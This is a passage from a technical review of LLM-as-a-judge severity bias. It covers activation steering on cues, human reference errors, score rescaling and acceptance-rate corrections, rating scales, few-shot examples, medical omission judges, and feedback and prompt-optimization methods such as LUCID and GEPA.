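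The researchers took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added seven kinds of favourable or unfavourable cues. Some unfavourable cues said that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, or suggested that an outdated model or an extremist had written it. Across seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points on average, while favourable ones raised them by at most 0.24. Even a note that most reviewers had liked the answer lowered the scores given by Llama 3.1 8B, the model the researchers studied in most detail.

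To find a direction, they used pairs of inputs, with and without a cue, in which the cue had lowered the score by at least two points. They recorded the activations for both inputs and estimated the direction that best captured the difference. Then they intervened at one layer:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

A positive α should make the judge treat a clean answer as if it had the cue, and a negative α should cancel the effect of a real cue. Adding random directions of the same size served as a control. The first two columns of numbers below show how far the distribution of scores moved, in points.

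| Unfavourable cue about | Adding the cue's direction | Adding a random direction | Share of the cue's effect removed by subtracting its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 1.62 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Other reviewers' opinions | 3.43 | 0.31 | 61% |
| Revision | 1.13 | 0.18 | 52% |

The contrast with random directions is good evidence that these directions influence the score. Subtracting them left 38% to 48% of the effect, so Xu and colleagues overstate the result when they say that it restores near-baseline scores. Using the direction for a different cue had a weaker effect than using the right one but a stronger effect than using a random one, so the cues seem to share part of their mechanism.

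The intervention made the judge stricter and also considerably changed how it ranked the answers. After the researchers added the direction for other reviewers' opinions, the rank correlation between the new and original scores was only 0.58.

The study explains judges' reactions to cues, which is narrower than explaining the severity offset. In the researchers' checks, the cues didn't change people's ratings of quality, so a judge that penalizes them would be harsher than people on work that contains them. But most essays and translations contain no such cues, and judges can still be harsh on them. To test harshness itself, researchers would have to find a direction from work that the judge scored lower than people did, then check whether subtracting it brings the judge's severity ratings for matched errors closer to the human labels.

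### Errors in the human reference

Human raters can also cause an offset by missing real errors that the judge finds, which makes the judge look harsh. The teaching assistants in Mahinpei and colleagues' study missed some errors, and the translation experts in Popov and colleagues' study may have too.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out how such mistakes affect a correct/incorrect label. Suppose a share θ of the answers is truly correct. People accept a share s of the correct answers and a share a of the incorrect ones, so overall they accept

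r = s × θ + a × (1 − θ)

Human errors can make a perfect judge look too strict or too lenient. If 80% of the answers are correct, and people accept 98% of those and 30% of the incorrect ones, they accept 84.4% in total. A perfect judge would accept 80% and look 4.4 percentage points too strict. If people instead accepted 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones, they would accept 74% in total, and the perfect judge would look 6 points too lenient.

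When s and a are known, we can recover the true share:

θ = (r − a) ÷ (s − a)

In the first example, this gives (0.844 − 0.30) ÷ 0.68 = 0.80. Finding s and a is difficult because it requires a set of answers whose correctness is more reliably established, for example by having experts settle disagreements. Without that set, we generally can't tell from a single human label per answer whether the judge is strict or the people are lenient. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes r more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The derivation is sound, but the researchers' experiments used benchmarks with known answers, so they didn't test the correction on real human mistakes.

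People may also grade more leniently because they tire and overlook more errors as they go on. If so, the judge should look harsher by comparison on the work they graded last. None of the studies described so far tests this.

### Disagreement between people

When people disagree with one another, a judge cannot agree with all of them. Habibullah and colleagues report that two human graders differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average, while their best judge had an average error of 1.64. The lower figure is weak evidence that the judge graded better than a person would, because the researchers picked that judge from 171 configurations. If they compared its scores with the average of the two graders' scores, it also had an easier target, because averaging would cancel out some of the graders' individual errors.

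In November 2026, He, Shan and colleagues tried to make such comparisons fairer in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They used ratings of 1,163 code summaries with three human raters each, 400 commit messages (notes describing a change to code) with six each, and 124 code samples with nine each. They sorted the items by how much the raters agreed and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

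People disagreed about how well half of the commit messages explained the reason for a change. On these messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63. Agreement between each person and the median of the other five was 0.57, and the difference could have been chance. People's agreement with one another was lower, at 0.40, because one person's rating is less steady than a median. In direct comparisons with individual raters, GPT-4 had a small advantage of 0.07.

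On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to outperform people by 0.43 even after this adjustment. The researchers then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested. That human seemed to outperform the other two by a similar amount, 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. Selecting items because certain raters disagreed on them guarantees that those raters will look worse than anyone else.

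Across all items, the best judge from each original study agreed with the median rating less than a person did. The gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 and was not always statistically significant. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. Disagreement among people therefore doesn't explain all of the difference between judges and people.

The judges also fell short on items where the human raters were unanimous. For instance, GPT-4-turbo's agreement (alpha) with people on how well such summaries covered the code was 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python. These figures probably make the judge look worse than it is, for the same reason that contested items make it look better. The raters' agreement on unanimous items is 1 by definition, but another person would probably have disagreed with them on some. Alpha also doesn't measure the direction of disagreement,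 so these results don't show whether people were more lenient than the judges.

### Which explanations have causal support

A cleaner test of several explanations would give people and judges the same list of errors, already located and confirmed, and ask only for severity labels. Longer lists and missed errors could not then affect the comparison. Changing the rubric, the examples or the background information one at a time would show which of them moves the labels. The evidence so far is more piecemeal:

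| Explanation | Evidence | Could it also produce leniency? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists of errors | Comparisons of counts and scores, no intervention | Yes, if the judge misses errors |
| Literal reading of the rubric | Researchers' reading of disagreements; experiments show only that wording affects severity | Yes, if people enforce the rubric more strictly than the judge |
| Avoiding the ends of the scale | Causal test of examples, which reduced the pattern; its origin is untested | Yes, on weak work |
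| Not knowing what matters | Causal test of medical context; otherwise correlations | Yes |
| Thinking for too long | Causal test of brief reasoning only, which raised scores | Not as proposed |
| Directions in the activations | Causal tests, but only for irrelevant cues | Yes, but favourable cues had little effect |
| Errors in the human reference | Mathematical derivation and examples of missed errors | Yes, if people reject good work |

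## Corrections that leave the judge's reasoning alone

We can correct a judge's scores without knowing why they are too low. The simplest methods adjust the scores after the judge has finished, and others change the rating scale or add a few graded examples to the prompt. All of these methods take little work, so feedback on a judge's reasoning is worth the extra work only if it corrects the scores better.

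### Rescaling five scores

Rescaling starts with an anchor set, a small set of items that both the judge and people have rated. The mean offset correction subtracts the average difference between them:

corrected score = judge's score − (judge's average − human average)

A linear mapping can also widen or narrow the spread of the scores:

corrected score = human average + b × (judge's score − judge's average)

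One choice for b is the standard deviation of the human scores divided by that of the judge's scores, which gives the corrected scores the same spread as the human ones.

Suppose people and a judge each give the same five essays marks out of 10. The judge's average is 5 and the people's is 6, so the offset correction adds 1 to every judge score. The human scores are twice as spread out as the judge's, so the scaling factor b is 2.

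| Essay | People | Judge | Judge after offset | Judge after linear mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Typical error | – | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.26 |

The typical error in the last row is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference from the human score.

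The offset correction makes the judge's average score match the human average, but it moves essays A and B, which the judge had already scored too high, further from the human scores. The linear mapping matches the human scores for A, D and E exactly. After either correction, B still scores higher than C, although people preferred C.

No single increasing mapping can fix that mistake, because such a mapping always turns a higher score from the judge into a higher corrected score. The judge gave B a 5 and C a 4, so B stays ahead of C, and the rest of the ranking doesn't change either.

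Correcting groups of scores separately can change their order. If a harsh judge graded half a class and a lenient one graded the other half, giving each judge its own offset can put students from the two halves in the right order. Changing the penalties for individual errors can also change the order. If a minor error takes off 1 point, a translation with one major error scores worse than one with four minor errors when a major error takes off 5 points, but better when it takes off 3.

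Rescaling a total doesn't change the judge's list of errors, so it can't improve or worsen agreement on which errors exist. In the earlier worked example, subtracting 12 from the judge's penalty would make the totals equal, but the judge's report would still contain the two exaggerated errors and the four extra ones.

### Rescaling real essay scores

Sunkavalli tested these corrections on the Portuguese essays, though not as part of the preregistered plan. Each of 200 random splits held back 400 essays for testing and drew the anchor essays from the rest. The table shows the typical error on the held-back essays, averaged over the 12 judges.

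| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear mapping | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 100 | 178 |

The first ten anchor essays bring most of the benefit. The three offset results fit the formula 159.6 × √(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of anchors, so even thousands of anchors would only reduce the typical error to about 160. The remaining error is mostly disagreement about particular essays, which no offset can remove. The linear mapping did slightly better, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

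A typical error of 160 points is still large. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180. The uncorrected judges had larger errors than that, and the corrected judges' errors were only 11% to 14% smaller than that.

Equipercentile mapping replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile. Sunkavalli attributes the method's poor result to overfitting, in which the mapping follows chance patterns in the anchor set. A simpler reason is probably that the judges' correlation with people averaged only about 0.515. With that correlation, stretching the judge's scores to match the human spread of 180 gives a typical error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or about 177, however many anchors there are.

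Multiplying the spread-matching b by the correlation gives the smallest error, 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or about 154, which matches Sunkavalli's linear result. But the corrected scores then have only about half the spread of the human scores, so excellent essays look less excellent and weak ones less weak.

The effect on students depends on the pass mark. Sunkavalli reports results for Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, at a pass mark of 600:

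| Correction (100 anchors) | Pass with people, fail with judge | Fail with people, pass with judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% of essays | 1% |
| Offset or linear mapping | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 14% | 14% |

The offset correction cuts the share of wrong decisions from 57% to 26%, but about one essay in six now passes when people would have failed it. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges is fit to make such decisions alone. This conclusion seems right for Nova Lite, but Nova Lite had the lowest correlation with people, so some of the other judges might do better.

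Each task needs its own offset, because the judges' severity relative to people shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations between the Portuguese and English essays. When a judge changes version, correcting each version with its own 100 anchors works well on average. It reduced the 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to 0.1 points, although any one correction could be off by about 13 points.

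Detecting that a new version scores differently takes less work, because a school can have both versions score the same essays without new human marks. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger version changes that Sunkavalli studied. The smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect.

### Correcting an acceptance rate

A judge that only accepts or rejects answers needs a different formula. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Their formula has the same form as Choi and colleagues' correction for human mistakes, with the judge in the human's place. If the judge accepts a share p of the answers, the estimated share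 that is really correct, θ, is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the researchers' main example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If 90% of the answers are correct, it accepts 84% and looks 6 points too strict. If only 50% are correct, it accepts 60% and looks 10 points too generous. At 75%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out. The same judge can therefore look too strict on one batch of answers and too generous on another with more errors, so an offset measured on the first batch can make the second batch's estimated score less accurate. Lee and colleagues' formula avoids this problem as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

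The drawback is that people have to label enough answers to estimate both properties. If the judge has graded a very large number of answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[(1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that people have labelled. Suppose this judge accepts 70% of a new batch, and people have labelled 100 answers of each kind. The corrected rate is 67%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. For a judge close to guessing, q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, so dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 makes the margin very large. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of.

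The formula corrects only the overall rate. That is enough to report a model's accuracy, but it doesn't show which of the judge's verdicts were wrong.

### A more flexible mapping

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, tried correcting the scores of individual judges in a jury. For each item, their program picks from ten models the judges most likely to agree with human experts, then takes a weighted average of their scores. The researchers used isotonic calibration to correct each judge separately on each dataset. This method can fit any mapping that never decreases, including one that gives several different scores the same corrected value.

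They measured the results with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. The two tasks were to rate how complete summaries were and to rate groundedness, which means how well the retrieved documents supported an answer.

| Task and dataset | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, all datasets | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| SummEval | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| TL;DR | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| UniSumEval | 0.61 | 0.58 |
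| Groundedness, all datasets | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| CAQA | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| HaluEval | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RAGTruth | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The jury's overall correlation for groundedness rose even though it didn't improve on any single dataset. Separate mappings probably caused this by making scores from different datasets more comparable, as with the two halves of the class.

Some individual judges changed more. On UniSumEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.54 after calibration turned many of its 5s into 4s. On RAGTruth, turning its 0s into 1s raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.58. For a few of the weakest judges, calibration gave every item in a dataset the same score, which left no ranking.

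Rank correlation is an odd test for a method meant to correct the level of the scores, because it measures only their order. Calibration may have brought the judges' averages much closer to people's, but the published results don't show by how much.

### Changing the scale

Another option is to change the rating scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so only the range differed.

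The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which falls when one group scores lower than the other, unlike Pearson's correlation.

| Scale | Agreement between models and people | Average difference (% of scale) | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1 | 0.957 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2 | 0.941 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5 | 0.953 |

The 0–5 scale did slightly better than the others overall. It had the highest agreement on four of the six benchmarks, each of which supplied 25 items. The 0–100 scale did better on sentence similarity, and the 0–10 scale on open-ended answers. Some of the drop on the 0–10 scale may come from the human raters. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.90 on the 0–5 scale to 0.84 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women hardly changed.

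A 0–5 scale is therefore a reasonable default, but there is no evidence that it makes judges less harsh. The study doesn't report whether the models scored above or below people.

It does show that changing the scale can change a model's ratings, even after all the scores are converted to the same range. Each model's toxicity ratings on the three scales agreed closely, at 0.95 on average, but for open-ended answers the average was only 0.74, and for Mistral 7B it was 0.48. So an offset measured on a 0–5 scale can't simply be multiplied by 20 and used on a 0–100 scale.

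### Good and bad examples

Examples in the prompt can greatly change how severely a judge rates. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of how fluent summaries were. People gave the top mark to 88% of items, while Gemini Flash gave it to 1%. With four examples in the prompt, Gemini Flash gave the top mark to 68%.

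Newer models have replaced that model, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The four examples could also have simply taught it that top marks were common, so the result doesn't show that it got better at recognizing fluent summaries. Across the study's ten datasets, examples generally improved the models' ratings, while asking for reasoning before the rating didn't have a similar benefit.

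The quality of the examples also matters. Popov and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 detailed instructions for marking translation errors, then added examples from different sources. The F1 scores measure how closely the errors the model marked match those the experts marked.

| Source of the examples | F1 |
|---|---|
| No examples | 39.3 |
| WMT annotators | 37.0 |
| One expert | 38.8 |
| Several experts who had resolved their disagreements (two examples) | 44.8 |

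The judge did worse with the WMT examples than with no examples. Popov and colleagues attribute this to noise in the annotations. Another possible reason is that WMT annotators mark far fewer errors than experts do, so their examples may have taught the judge to overlook errors experts would mark.

The researchers chose the two best examples to cover as many types and severities of error as possible. These examples raised recall from 31% to 40%, while precision fell only from 54% to 51%. The judge found 63% of the errors that experts had marked as major, up from 53%. F1 rose from 37.5 to 47.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 30.7 to 41.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding more examples made the results vary less but hardly changed their average.

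These are mostly improvements in detection. When GPT-5.2 underrated 30% of the major errors it found, as described earlier, its prompt already included two good examples. The study has no matching figure without examples, so we can't tell whether they made its severity ratings better or worse. Prompt changes can also have the opposite of their intended effect. The models that checked hotel advertisements reported more errors after researchers asked for leniency and added an example of a correct advertisement.

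### What medical judges miss

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, separated missing an error from underrating it. They asked three judges, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM 70B (a version of Llama with extra biomedical training), whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out information that patients needed.

The first dataset, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians listed what each answer left out and how harmful the omission was, and 34% of the answers counted as incomplete. The second has 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, where 77% of the answers counted as incomplete. Its human reference is less direct because clinicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 decided which ones each answer met.

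The judges rated answers on one of two scales. On the three-level scale, they marked an answer as having an omission of great clinical significance, one of little significance, or none, and only the first made it incomplete. The five-level scale was based on possible harm, and answers at the lowest three levels counted as incomplete.

DeLucia and colleagues then added three examples to the prompt for the first scale and ten to the prompt for the second. They also instructed the judge to search actively for missing information and to explain its rating in four steps: identify the medical problem, list what a doctor would consider, note what the answer left out, and weigh how much that mattered. Because they made these changes together, the results can't be attributed to the examples alone.

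The table shows the share of answers that each judge called incomplete, calculated from the published precision and recall. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the judge scores a complete answer above an incomplete one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset, judge and scale | Called incomplete, original prompt | Called incomplete, new prompt | AUC, original prompt | AUC, new prompt |
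|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HealthBench (reference: 77%)** | | | | |
| Llama, three levels | 3% | 43% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Llama, five levels | 23% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini, three levels | 34% | 54% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, five levels | 61% | 80% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| **MedExpert (reference: 34%)** | | | | |
| Llama, three levels | 0% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama, five levels | 15% | 71% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
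| GPT-5 Mini, three levels | 45% | 73% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 Mini, five levels | 90% | 97% | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The new prompts made every judge stricter, whether or not it had been too lenient before. On HealthBench this brought the judges closer to the reference. On MedExpert, all four combinations in the table ended up too strict, and Llama with five levels went from 15% to 71%, while the reference was 34%.

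The judges hardly became better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Across all three judges, the AUC changed by less than 0.02 on average. DeLucia and colleagues describe it as flat in all cases, but it rose by 0.10 for Llama with three levels on HealthBench and fell by 0.06 for GPT-5 Mini. The highest AUC with either prompt was 0.66, and clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. None of these judges is a leading model as of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

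The researchers also looked at why judges rated an answer complete when it was labeled incomplete in the reference. With the original three-level prompt, the judge missed the omission in 77% of these cases. With the new prompt, that share fell to 50%, but the share in which the judge identified the omission and treated it as unimportant rose by 27 percentage points. On the five-level scale, missed omissions fell from 64% to 54% of cases, and those treated as unimportant rose by 13 points.

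These are shares of the incomplete answers that the judge called complete, and that total also fell. On the three-level scale, the published recall figures imply a drop from about 3,000 to 2,000. The number of dismissed omissions must still have risen there, so with the new prompt the judge noticed some omissions it had previously missed but underrated them. On the five-level scale, the total halved, and the number of dismissed omissions may have fallen.

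Judges also made the opposite mistake of calling complete answers incomplete, usually because they treated a minor gap as serious. With the new three-level prompt, judges demanded detail that only a doctor would need in 34% of these cases, up from 15% before. Making a judge stricter or more lenient overall can't correct it if it both underrates serious omissions and exaggerates trivial ones.

Even when the judge and the reference both called an answer incomplete, the judge identified all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns in only 25% of cases, and none of them in 30%. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead flagged missing advice about when to stop exercising and about conditions such as preeclampsia.

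The figures on reasons and types of mistake are less certain than the rest, because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, sorted the cases. If the figures are roughly right, a program that used the judge's explanations to improve the answers would often add information the clinician hadn't asked for and leave out the warning the patient needed.

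## Feedback on a judge's reasoning without retraining

The new prompts made the medical judges stricter but hardly better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. The prompts contained instructions to look harder, but little about where the judges' verdicts differed from clinicians'. LUCID, a method Murugaboopathy and colleagues published in November 2026, gives the judge feedback on how its verdicts differ from experts' before it grades again.

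### How LUCID works

In LUCID's main test, GPT-5-mini judges each step of another model's mathematics solutions as either sound or unsound. It can't rate errors on a Likert scale or label them minor or major, so the test measures how strict the judge is about accepting steps but not how severe it considers the errors it finds.

One round goes as follows:

1. The judge labels all the steps.
2. The researchers compare its labels with experts' on a sample of steps. The bias is the share of steps that the judge calls sound minus the share that experts call sound, so a negative number means a strict judge. They also calculate the bias for six types of step, such as computation and verification, and check whether it changes over the course of a solution.
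3. They continue only if the overall bias is larger than two standard errors and larger than two percentage points. The standard error allows for the fact that steps from the same problem tend to share mistakes.
4. They put the results, such as the judge's 83.1% acceptance rate against the experts' 91.3%, into a fixed template and add it to the grading prompt.
5. The judge grades a new set of steps, along with a fresh sample that experts have labelled. The researchers keep the new labels only if the bias on the fresh sample is closer to zero than before.

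The main test used 1,000 steps, of which experts considered 84 unsound. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| | First pass | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (judge minus experts) | −7.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Sound steps rejected, out of 916 | 144 | 76 |
| Unsound steps caught, out of 84 | 18 | 17 |
| Accuracy | 79.0% | 85.7% |

One round of feedback removed almost all of the bias, and the judge detected only one fewer error. In one problem, f(x) = x² − 2x + 5 and g(x) = x + 3. The judge had rejected the correct step "g(f(x)) = f(x) + 3" but accepted it after the feedback.

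The feedback fixed the judge's excessive strictness, but the judge still missed four out of five unsound steps.

The result also held up in repeat tests. Accuracy averaged 85.3% over four runs and rose by 6.2 points on a separate set of 5,000 steps. But the message in the main test was based on expert labels for all 594,690 steps in the collection, which nobody would have in practice. When the message was based on only 1,000 labelled steps, the remaining bias was −1.9 points instead of −0.9.

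### Did the judge get better at finding errors?

Murugaboopathy and colleagues conclude that the feedback shifted the judge's threshold for calling a step unsound but did not change how well it told sound steps from unsound ones. They base this on a smaller test of all 84 unsound steps and 84 randomly chosen sound ones, where accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%.

That test probably understates the improvement. Its figures imply that the judge initially rejected only 6 of the 84 sound steps (7%), compared with 16% in the full set. The randomly drawn sound steps happened to be easy, so there were few false alarms to remove.

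The full set looks more favourable. Discrimination, measured as d′ from signal detection theory, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.55. If the feedback had only moved the judge's threshold, the judge should have caught about 10 unsound steps afterwards, but it caught 17. With so few unsound steps, the improvement could still be partly luck, and a d′ of 0.55 is still poor discrimination.

The researchers also tried simpler corrections that did not have the judge reread the steps. Adjusting its acceptance rate to match the experts' also brought accuracy to 84.6%, but the judge then caught only 7 of the 84 unsound steps. Flipping its labels at random within each type of step left between 5 and 6 caught. This comparison also suggests that rereading the steps with the message in the prompt helped the judge identify which of its rejections were mistaken.

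The experiment lacks an important control, because the researchers never had the judge grade the steps a second time without the feedback message. Their "no feedback" figure comes from the first pass, so some of the improvement could come from a second look or from the change in the prompt's wording. In another test, they replaced the judge's errors with random ones, and feedback left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 78.6% to 81.2% compared with 80.4% before. This makes it less likely that any second pass would have improved accuracy, but it doesn't replace the missing control.

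### What the message has to contain

The details in the message made little difference. Average accuracy was 85.3% when the message gave only the judge's overall bias, and 84.1% in the same set of runs when it also covered the types of step and the trend over the solution. That difference could be chance. Accuracy was lower, at 81.3%, when the message described only the trend. Long and short wordings did about equally well.

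LUCID is therefore closer to an instruction to be more lenient by a measured amount than to feedback on reasoning. The prompt included how far the judge over-rejected steps, but not what was wrong with its reasons for rejecting any particular step. On ProcessBench, another set of mathematics solutions, LUCID still reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with at most 84.0% for prompts with up to ten fixed examples.

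A single message for the whole dataset also can't fully correct a bias that varies with a step's position in the solution. In the first fifth of each solution, the judge's acceptance rate was 2.7 points higher than the experts', and in the last fifth it was 32.2 points lower. When the researchers tested only steps from the second half of solutions, feedback reduced the bias from −18.4 points to −8.5, so the judge was still noticeably stricter than the experts there.

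The message depends on the expert labels being right. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random before calculating the bias, the feedback reduced the judge's bias only from −7.8 points to −6.6. With 91.3% of steps sound, random flips lower the apparent share to about 83%. That is almost exactly the share the judge accepted, so human labels with this many errors would make a strict judge look unbiased.

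### When the feedback goes too far

The table below shows results from other tests of LUCID. The gap is the absolute size of the bias, in percentage points. F1, calculated here for unsound steps, measures how well the judge detects errors.

| Steps | Judge | Gap before | Gap after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, main test | GPT-5-mini | 7.8 | 0.9 | 0.146 | 0.192 |
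| Mathematics, second half of solutions | GPT-5-mini | 18.4 | 8.5 | 0.172 | 0.161 |
| Mathematics, new problems, 489 expert labels | GPT-5-mini | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.128 |
| Mathematics, new problems, 1,000 expert labels | GPT-5-mini | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.120 | 0.067 |
| Mathematics, main test | GLM-5.2 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.143 | 0.138 |
| ProcessBench | GPT-5-mini | 13.0 | 4.2 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Science (EntailmentBank) | GPT-5-mini | 5.8 | 3.4 | Not reported | Not reported |
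| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | GPT-5-mini | 89.2 | 2.6 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Web tasks, balanced sample | GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 38.6 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | GPT-5-mini | 4.8 | 4.8 | Not reported | Not reported |

Overcorrection was clearest on the balanced web sample. The judge had no overall bias there, but after a message about its strictness it accepted far too many steps. If half the steps were unsound, as "balanced" suggests, then based on the published figures the judge caught about half of the unsound steps before the feedback and only about a fifth afterwards. Accuracy alone would not reveal this, because it rose from 50.8% to 61.0%.

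LUCID's checks would have prevented this case. The gap of 0.4 points was well within two standard errors, so under the researchers' rule the judge would have received no feedback. The rule would also have skipped Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which ended up slightly further from the experts' rate after receiving a message about GPT-5-mini's bias. On the logic problems, the rule allowed the feedback but then discarded the new labels because the gap hadn't shrunk.

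The largest gain was on the other web sample, where accuracy rose from 10.8% to 97.4%, but it is less impressive than it looks. In both versions, the accuracy and the gap add up to 100%, so every mistake was a sound step that the judge rejected. The same is true of the science sample. Both samples probably contained no unsound steps, in which case a judge that accepted every step would have scored 100%.

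The final check also has a weakness, because it measures only the gap. On the new problems, the message based on 1,000 labels almost closed the gap while F1 fell by nearly half, and LUCID would have kept those labels. F1 did not fall like this with the message based on 489 labels, so the drop may be mostly noise from a small number of unsound steps. Even so, anyone who cares about detection should use the same labelled sample to check that the judge still catches the errors it caught before, which requires no new labels.

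### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

LUCID uses the same template for every judge. A more flexible approach is to have a language model study a judge's mistakes and write new instructions for it. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this that works for any system that runs on prompts.

GEPA starts with a simple prompt and two sets of examples, one for learning and one for comparing prompts. The system works through a few of the learning examples. A second model reads the current prompt, the system's reasoning traces, its scores and any written feedback, identifies what went wrong, and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same few examples, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on the whole comparison set. GEPA repeats this until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the highest average score on the comparison set.

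If GEPA always revised the current best prompt, it could get stuck with one that further revisions don't improve, so it also keeps prompts that do best on particular examples. If prompt A does best on six of ten examples and prompt B on the other four, GEPA keeps both and has a 60% chance of revising A next and a 40% chance of revising B.

Agrawal and colleagues note that the written feedback can include people's explanations of their ratings. For a translation judge, an expert could explain why a repeated phrase is only a minor error, and the second model would read this alongside the judge's reasons for calling it major. The feedback would then address the judge's reasoning as well as its rating. However, the researchers tested GEPA on question answering, mathematics, instruction following and similar tasks, not on grading.

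### Optimizing for recall or for closeness

When others have used GEPA on judges, the results have depended on what they set it to improve. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used it to help judges find errors in records of AI agents' work. Each judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and looked for one kind of problem. The table shows the share of human-annotated errors that two of the judges found.

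| Judge | Generic prompt | With hand-written additions | Optimized with GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | 33.3% | 52.4% | 76.2% |
| Logical consistency | 57.9% | 83.6% | 88.8% |

There were only 14 plan-quality errors, so the gain over the hand-written prompt was between 3 and 4 errors. For logical consistency, the gain was about 7 errors out of 140.

The researchers optimized the prompts for recall, partly because the annotators had missed some real errors. But a judge can raise its recall by flagging more text as wrong, and they don't report false alarms for the optimized prompts. They didn't optimize for severity either, although the annotators had rated each error's impact as low, medium or high.

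A judge can find most errors and still score more harshly than people do. With a hand-written prompt, the efficiency judge found 93% of the annotated errors, but when scores were grouped into three bands, it matched a person's band on only 36% of the records. Jia and colleagues suspect that it scored lower than people because it also penalized problems unrelated to efficiency.

To save time, they used another language model to decide whether each judge had found an annotated error, and this model was also strict. Given the same prompt, human reviewers credited the tool-use judge with 96.9% of the errors, while the model credited it with 78.6%. The recall figures in the table come from this model, so they may all be too low.

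In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) instead tried to bring the judges' scores close to human scores. GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4 rated turns in conversations between shoppers and chatbots for problems such as bias and toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 5. An optimizer periodically revised the prompt using the human ratings collected so far. The researchers tried GEPA, four other optimizers and several combinations.

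Each test covered a stream of 500 turns, and the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores after the 214th. The table shows the reduction in GPT-5.4-nano's mean absolute error, relative to the original prompt, on streams that started with low scores. In "rubric rewriting", a stronger model wrote 12 new versions of the scoring criteria and the researchers' program kept the best.

| Optimizer | Before the change | Just after it | At the end |
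|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 53% lower | 1% lower | 16% lower |
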